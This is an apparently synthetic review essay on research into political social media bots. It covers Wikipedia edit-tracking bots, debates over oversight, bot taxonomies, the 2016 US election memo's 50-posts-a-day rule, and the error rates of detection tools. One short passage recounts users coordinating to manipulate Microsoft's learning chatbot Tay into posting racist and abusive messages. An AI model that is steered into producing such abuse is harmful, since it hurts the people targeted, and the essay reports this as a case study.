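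The comparison is a little unfair to the journalists, whose job is to report unusual events. It was newsworthy that someone using a government address had deleted a paragraph about an ethics complaint from a politician's page, even if most other edits only corrected punctuation. The stories mislead when they treat such edits as typical. Ford and colleagues argued that the bot made this more likely, because people took it for a neutral record when it showed only part of what the government did on Wikipedia.

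The number of edits reported by the bot fell over time. Clarke had warned in 2016 that outrage over a few edits could have a "chilling effect" on public servants who wanted to contribute, and Ford and colleagues suggested that bad publicity had changed public servants' behaviour. A former ministerial staffer told them about warning a colleague that the bot could trace edits. But officials could avoid the bot by logging in, so the fall may not mean that they edited less. Ruest thought new rules on the use of work computers might also have contributed. The researchers acknowledged that no public data could confirm the reason for the fall.

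### Tay and "symbiotic agency"

Unlike most political bots, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people it talked to. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the persona of a young American woman, and took it offline 16 hours later, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack, while critics blamed Microsoft for releasing such a bot on a platform known for harassment.

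In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) studied how people explained what had happened with Tay. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found two main themes. Some people saw Tay as a victim that reflected the worst of humanity, and others saw it as a threat, often with references to films such as *The Terminator*. Neff and Nagy did not report how many tweets fitted each theme, so their study doesn't show how common each reaction was.

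Neff and Nagy found neither explanation satisfactory and proposed "symbiotic agency" instead. The psychologist Albert Bandura had used "proxy agency" to mean getting something done through someone else. Neff and Nagy extended this to technology: people act through a bot, and the bot affects what they perceive and do. Their best evidence was XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot in China that used similar technology without turning abusive, which suggested that the code alone could not explain Tay's behaviour. But the two bots differed in language, audience and platform, and much of the information about XiaoIce came from Microsoft employees.

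The concept helps describe how Tay's tweets came about, but it does not settle who should have prevented them. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) addressed that question in *Tay is you*, arguing that bots cannot directly bear responsibility because this requires agency and rationality.

### Who should oversee bots and algorithms?

Woolley and Howard presented the articles on regulation as a disagreement, with Nathalie Maréchal favouring oversight by the state and Brent Mittelstadt by the platforms, but the articles are less clearly opposed than that.

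Maréchal (2016), in *When Bots Tweet*, proposed rules for platforms based on companies' responsibility to respect human rights. Under these rules, platforms would label bots clearly, stop them from contacting people without consent, and prevent bot owners from using the data their bots collect for undisclosed purposes. The rules would apply equally in every country and to every party, so that companies would not have to judge whose political aims were legitimate. Maréchal compared Twitter, Facebook, Reddit and Telegram and found that none met this standard. Twitter's written policies came closest, but the company enforced them haphazardly and relied mainly on users to report violations.

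Maréchal counted likes and retweets as contact, so the consent rule covers them too. One of the bots in Kollanyi's collection, @YourRepsOnGuns, retweeted any member of Congress who mentioned firearms. Under this rule, it would have needed the politicians' permission, which would defeat the purpose of a bot meant to monitor them.

Mittelstadt (2016), in *Auditing for Transparency in Content Personalization Systems*, focused more on the systems that choose what each person sees. Mittelstadt argued that citizens may have a political right to know how these systems influence them, and that platforms have an ethical duty to audit them. An audit can examine how an algorithm reaches its decisions or what effects those decisions have, for instance whether different political groups receive different content. Both kinds of audit are difficult. Companies keep their algorithms secret, and even an expert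 may not be able to interpret the rules a machine-learning system has developed. Users can't check either, because they never see what the system left out. Mittelstadt concluded that audits were infeasible unless platforms cooperated or regulators compelled them, and suggested a regulatory body as one possibility. Although the introduction associates Mittelstadt with platforms, Mittelstadt wrote more about state regulation than Maréchal did.

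Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2016), in *When the Algorithm Itself is a Racist*, asked what an analyst needs to know to judge an algorithm improper, unethical or illegal in itself. They argued that analysts can make this judgement about a particular published algorithm, disagreeing with those who thought basic algorithms were too complex for ethical analysis. Sandvig's earlier work had described how outsiders could test secret systems, for example by creating fake accounts and comparing what each one is shown. Sandvig sued the US government to protect this kind of research.

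In *Growing Bot Security*, Guilbeault (2016) thought that better detection and more alert users would not be enough, because the platforms' own features made bots convincing. A profile page gives a bot a ready-made identity, and short posts hide its poor language skills. Visible popularity counts encourage people to accept connections from strangers, and public data helps operators choose their targets. Guilbeault cited experiments in which botnets infiltrated Facebook with a success rate of more than 80 percent. The remedy would be to redesign these features, but platforms profit from many of them.

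The British experiment suggests a limit to Guilbeault's argument. A platform's design can help a bot pass as a person without giving anyone a reason to listen to it. The volunteers' accounts had the same kind of profile page as everyone else's, and people still ignored them.

### The gaps Shorey and Howard identified

Samantha Shorey and Philip Howard closed the special section with a review based on the literature and consultations with researchers. They called for more work on China, foreign interference in democratic debate, public services, national security, and civic engagement in Latin America, Africa and Asia. They also wanted researchers to add more evidence to the theory through audits, network ethnography and studies of the economics behind algorithms.

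Foreign interference became a major research subject in the months after the US election of November 2016. The Oxford team's 2017 country studies covered China, Taiwan and Brazil, but no African country.

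## How political bots were sorted and counted

*Automating Power* (Woolley, 2016), published a few months before the special section, catalogued political bots worldwide using news reports. It listed three main uses. Some bots raised politicians' follower counts to make them look popular, and some flooded news feeds with spam during elections and crises, which made it harder for activists to organise. Others spread propaganda for governments.

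### A catalogue built from news reports

The team began collecting cases in August 2014 and described its procedure in *Architecture for Understanding the Automated Imaginary* (Abokhodair, Woolley and colleagues, 2015). They read a sample of the cases and wrote a codebook with seven headings: the botnet's name, its description, the area of life it affected, the target country, the target organisation, the suspected operator and the operator's goal. Three people coded each case separately, and the team then tested how well the coders agreed.

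The number of cases is unclear. Abokhodair and colleagues reported "more than 68", but their 174 completed codings, at three per case, account for only 58 cases. Bruns (2015), in *Understanding the Uses of Political Bots*, his notes on a talk Woolley gave that October, recorded about 100 cases in 40 countries. Howard (2015), in *5 Countries That Use Bots to Spread Political Propaganda*, put the total at more than 100 by December. Yet *The Web of False Information* (2018), a review of research on online falsehoods, describes the published paper as an analysis of 41 articles. These numbers may not conflict, since one article can cover several cases, but the larger figure comes from talks and press coverage.

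Abokhodair and colleagues defended using news reports, arguing that political bots were new and that scholars of protest had long worked from newspapers. The method is reasonable for finding out what people do with bots but much worse for finding out how often they do it, because the data omit any bot that no journalist noticed, and a country with a busy technology press will seem to have more bots than one without.

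News reports can also be wrong. During the 2013 provincial election in Nova Scotia, a faction of the hacker collective Anonymous alleged that the governing New Democratic Party had hired bots, and the press reported the claim before the parties and academic researchers dismissed it. Journalists also use "bot" for accounts that people run. An essay on the website Tiny Subversions observed that the word had become shorthand for "fake" and could describe an employee in a call centre. Checking that three coders agree doesn't catch these errors, because all three read the same article.

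The column for the suspected operator is probably the least reliable. Abokhodair and colleagues wrote that programmers employed by Syrian intelligence had spread the pro-government bots, and cited a newspaper commentary from April 2011. Researchers including Bonneau and Tucker later wrote that the evidence of undemocratic governments using bots was abundant but anecdotal.

The Oxford project's next inventory, *Troops Trolls and Troublemakers* (2017), counted organisations instead of bots. It compared government, military and party teams in 28 countries by their messages, methods, budgets and staff. This approach avoided having to decide which accounts were automated, but it could not show how much of the conversation came from bots.

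### Amplifiers, dampeners, transparency bots and servants

In *Computational Propaganda in Canada*, one of the project's nine country studies, McKelvey and Dubois (2017) sorted bots by their role in political communication. An amplifier promotes a voice or message, and a dampener stifles one. A transparency bot publishes information that helps people hold someone to account. A servant bot does repetitive work for its owner, such as checking government websites for changes.

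To look for amplifiers, McKelvey and Dubois collected 3,001,493 tweets with the hashtags #cdnpoli or #elxn42 from the last seven weeks of the 2015 federal election. They manually inspected the accounts that tweeted more than ten times a day, considering how much each one retweeted, which sources it used and whether it had since disappeared. At least five looked like bots. These five sent 32,129 tweets, about 1 percent of the total, and at least three attacked the prime minister, Stephen Harper. McKelvey and Dubois found no traceable effect on the election.

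Not all of the five accounts were deceptive. @hashtag_cdnpoli simply retweeted political news. By May 2017, it had sent 26,000 tweets and gained 292 followers. @MapleLeaks mostly advertised its own website and Facebook page, and other users complained that it was repetitive.

The evidence for dampeners came from news stories and interviews. Benjamin Perrin, a law professor, tweeted about a hashtag celebrating Harper's resignation and received one hostile reply around noon. By mid-afternoon that reply had more than 1,000 likes and retweets, which Perrin attributed to bots. The main example was the denial-of-service attack, in which many computers overload a website until it stops working. Anonymous used one against government sites and the site of Justin Trudeau, then the Liberal leader, to protest a surveillance bill.

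McKelvey and Dubois quote the 2016 definition of a political bot at the start of their paper, but many of their examples do not fit it. The computers in a denial-of-service attack do not imitate people on social media. The profile of @gccaedits, which tweeted anonymous Wikipedia edits from Canadian government addresses, identifies it as a bot. Project Arachnid, a servant bot, searches the web for images of child abuse and sends notices asking sites to remove them. The wider scope is an advantage because the paper is about political automation in general.

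The four types also overlap. The bots that attacked Perrin amplified a reply in order to dampen Perrin. The office of Ontario's premier, Kathleen Wynne, used software that removed Facebook comments containing banned words. McKelvey and Dubois class this software as a servant, though it would be a dampener to someone whose comment was removed.

In a later review, Woolley sorted political bots differently again, into listener, spam, wiki-edit, sleeper, troll and honeypot bots. Some of these names describe a task and others a tactic. A sleeper bot is an account that stays almost unused for years until an important event, when it might become a spambot or a troll.

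### Six things called bots

In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault sorted uses of the word "bot" into six categories: web robots such as search-engine crawlers, chatbots, spambots, social bots, hand-run accounts (sockpuppets and trolls), and cyborgs. Spambots included hijacked computers that send junk email, programs that fill comment sections, and spam accounts on social media. They treated political bots as a subcategory of social bots.

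Cyborgs are the hardest accounts to count. An early definition, by Zi Chu and colleagues in 2010, covered both a "bot-assisted human" and a "human-assisted bot", which could include almost anyone who schedules posts. Gorwa and Guilbeault asked whether a person who uses TweetDeck, a popular tool for managing several accounts, is a cyborg, and whether a broadcaster is one if its account tweets headlines automatically under occasional supervision. They also warned that the best academic detection methods could not reliably identify cyborgs, because a little human activity was enough to make the software misclassify them.

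Since no fixed list would stay accurate for long, Gorwa and Guilbeault recommended asking how a bot works (structure), what it can do (function), and what people use it for (use). The table applies the schemes to @gccaedits and to a paid-for bot that follows a politician while posing as an ordinary user.

| Scheme | @gccaedits | Paid follower bot |
|---|---|---|
| Woolley and Howard's 2016 definition | No, because it does not pose as a person | Yes, unless "learn from" is taken literally |
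| Main uses in Woolley's catalogue | None of the three | Inflating follower counts |
| McKelvey and Dubois | Transparency bot | Amplifier |
| Gorwa and Guilbeault: kind | Social bot | Social bot |
| Structure | A program that matches Wikipedia edits to a list of addresses | A program that runs many accounts |
| Function | Posts publicly and says it is a bot | Follows accounts and may never post |
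| Use | Exposing government edits | Making a politician look popular |

The 2016 definition covers only deceptive bots, which suits a study of propaganda. McKelvey and Dubois's types are more useful to a regulator. Canada's election law, for instance, treats a message as advertising if someone pays to place it, so a party that hires an amplifier bot may have to declare the cost. A transparency bot instead raises questions about copyright and access to public data.

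Banning automation is a crude remedy, based on Gorwa and Guilbeault's questions. The librarian's bot and the follower bot can use the same connection to Twitter, so closing it would stop both. The seller of followers could then switch to software that simulates clicks on the website. A rule about function, such as requiring bots to identify themselves, would affect only the follower bot, but someone would first have to detect it.

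### The 2016 election memo

The project's best-known count relied on posting frequency rather than detection software. Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016), in *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election*, analysed 18.9 million tweets posted between 1 and 9 November 2016 with hashtags about the presidential election. They classed an account as highly automated if it posted at least 50 times a day with one of the hashtags, or 450 times over the nine days.

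Of the 3.7 million accounts, 4,160 met this standard, about one in 900. They produced 17.9 percent of the tweets, or roughly 90 a day each, while the average account tweeted once every two days.

The memo's headline result was that highly automated accounts sent five pro-Trump tweets for every pro-Clinton tweet. Kollanyi and colleagues sorted tweets by hashtag, and the ratio compares tweets that used only one side's hashtags:

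| | Pro-Trump | Pro-Clinton | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 10,426,547 | 3,618,778 | 2.9 |
| Share from highly automated accounts | 22.9% | 13.6% | 1.7 |
| Tweets from highly automated accounts | about 2.39 million | about 0.49 million | 4.9 |

The 4.9 is the product of the two ratios above it, so most of the gap came from the greater overall volume of pro-Trump tweets. If the two sides had been equally automated, the ratio would still have been 2.9 to 1, and among the less active accounts it was about 2.6 to 1. Automation widened an existing imbalance, though a reader who sees only "5:1" could easily think automation created it.

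Hashtags are also a rough guide to opinion. Kollanyi and colleagues counted tweets with #Trump as pro-Trump and tweets with #Hillary as pro-Clinton, so a tweet that used #Trump to insult Trump was counted as support for him.

In the memo, Kollanyi and colleagues claimed that the gap widened from 4:1 at the first debate to 5:1 by election day. Their figures are 4.4, 4.2 and 6.9 for the three debates and 4.9 for the election, so the ratio rose sharply at the third debate and then fell. They warned readers to compare the samples with care because they used different hashtags and covered different lengths of time. They also wrote that political bot activity had reached "an all-time high", although the highly automated share was lower in the election sample than at any of the debates. They attributed the drop to the longer sample and to operators switching off their accounts after the vote.

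The memo's clearest contradiction is over the word "bots". In the abstract, Kollanyi and colleagues write that "political bot activity" had peaked, and that campaigners and programmers used automation in a "deliberate and strategic" way. In the findings, they concede that very active people might post 50 times a day, especially by retweeting, and that "it is likely that not all of these are bot accounts". They don't report checking how many were bots. Posting rates also can't show that automation was used strategically. The busiest accounts went quiet after election day, but a person who had spent the week campaigning for Trump might also have stopped once he had won.

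In October 2016, Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley's *Data Memo Second Presidential Debate* attributed about a third of the pro-Trump traffic to "bots and highly automated accounts", a phrase that can include accounts partly run by people. Woolley's 2018 dissertation cited the team's work for the claim that bots "disproportionately amplified" Trump's ideas, without noting that people may have partly run some of the accounts.

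An earlier count by Howard and Kollanyi, of tweets about the British referendum on leaving the European Union, also seems to have changed in the retelling. *The Web of False Information* reports that 1 percent of accounts produced 33 percent of the messages. *Characterizing Long-Running Political Phenomena on Social Media* (2019), apparently using the same figure, states that political bots generated almost a third of the content.

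### Errors in the 50-post rule

Fifty posts a day is one every 19 minutes for 16 hours. A retired person who spends the evening retweeting could easily pass that and be wrongly counted as a bot, a false positive.

The rule also misses bots. During the 2017 election in British Columbia, the analytics firm MentionMapp identified 280 bots that retweeted @ReverendSM. Each did so only once, because it was mixing the retweet into a stream of unrelated posts. A researcher looking for accounts that posted 50 times a day on the election hashtag would probably have found none of the 280.

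McKelvey and Dubois made better use of posting rates than Kollanyi and colleagues, who used the rate as the final test. McKelvey and Dubois set a lower cut-off, ten tweets a day, but used it only to choose which accounts to inspect.

The project does not seem to have replied to its critics in detail, but its defence is fairly clear from the memo and from Howard's comments to Laursen. The memo argued that people would find such a pace very hard to maintain without software, and that the rule caught "probable" cases of automation. Laursen reported that Howard's academic term for bots was "highly automated accounts". Howard also said that occasionally someone came forward to say "I'm not a bot", and "then we have a conversation".

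That is a weak safeguard, since the memo does not list the 4,160 accounts and most people would never know they had been counted. The stronger defence is that the result matters even if many of the accounts belonged to people. A tenth of one percent of the accounts produced nearly a fifth of the conversation, which would have misled anyone who judged public opinion by those hashtags. But this finding is about how few people or programs dominated the discussion, and the term "highly active accounts" would have described them without guessing whether they were automated.

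### The dispute over Botometer

Many other researchers used Botometer, a detection tool developed at Indiana University. It was trained on accounts that people had labelled as bots or humans, and it scored new accounts by features such as their profiles, timing, language and connections. Badawy, Ferrara and Lerman (2018), in *Analyzing the Digital Traces of Political Manipulation*, used similar software on Twitter accounts from the 2016 election and estimated that 4.9 percent of the liberal users and 6.2 percent of the conservative users were bots. Both figures are far higher than the memo's one account in 900, but the methods detect different things, and the software can flag an account that hardly ever posts.

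Bot-detection tools are limited because nobody has a reliable "ground truth", a set of accounts correctly labelled as bots or humans. Gorwa and Guilbeault pointed out that the software depends on human labels, although people are not very good at recognising bots. Platforms can check internet addresses and sign-in details, which academics cannot see.

In 2020, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested Botometer over three months on 4,134 English and German accounts already known to be bots or people. It mistook people for bots and bots for people, and it did worse in German. Some accounts' scores changed enough over time to move them from one category to the other. Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as bots based on Botometer scores, and reported in 2022 that they found no social bots among them.

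Even a fairly accurate tool can produce mostly false positives when bots are rare. Suppose that 1 percent of a million accounts are bots, and that a tool catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the accounts run by people. It will flag 9,000 bots and 49,500 people, so about 85 percent of the flagged accounts will belong to people.

Gallwitz and Kreil's result is a serious problem for the studies they checked, but it doesn't show that political bots were imaginary. Thomas and colleagues had registration and login records for the Russian accounts of 2011, which are much better evidence than a score. Gallwitz and Kreil had to judge accounts from the outside and might have missed a very good imitation, though it is unlikely that hundreds of ordinary-looking users were all imitations.

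None of these tests applies directly to the election memo, which did not use Botometer. Gallwitz and Kreil also objected to crude rules of thumb for identifying bots, and the 50-post rule is open to that criticism. Outsiders could measure Botometer's errors against test data, but nobody knows the error rate of the 50-post rule.

### Counts from 2025

Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, collected 18 academic definitions published since 2016 and objected that many treated bots as malicious. They proposed defining a bot by what it does, as an automated account that creates, distributes or collects content, or forms and dissolves relationships. An account no longer has to imitate people or manipulate opinion to count as a bot, so @gccaedits and the paid follower both qualify.

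Ng and Carley used a program called BotHunter to label about 200 million Twitter users in seven datasets, on subjects ranging from elections to the film *Black Panther*. On average it classed about 20 percent of users as bots, but 43 percent in the data on the 2020 US election. Ng and Carley suggest treating 20 percent as a baseline and a higher figure as a sign that bot operators are interested in the event.

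That reading depends on BotHunter making the same mistakes everywhere. During an election, people post, retweet and use hashtags more, which could lead the software to classify them as automated. Even if the 43 percent is right, it is the share of accounts automated for any reason, not the share that were manipulative. Ng and Carley also found that bots used more hashtags and people replied more, but some of these differences may come from how BotHunter sorted the accounts.

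Language also makes it hard to survey bots worldwide, as Woolley did in 2016. *Social Cyber Geographical Worldwide Inventory of Bots* (2025), which covers about 31 million users who posted in many languages about the coronavirus pandemic in 2021, notes that most detection programs were built for English. Both of these recent counts also rely on old posts. Twitter, now called X, ended free access to its data in 2023, so researchers have much less material from the period when language models began producing humanlike text.
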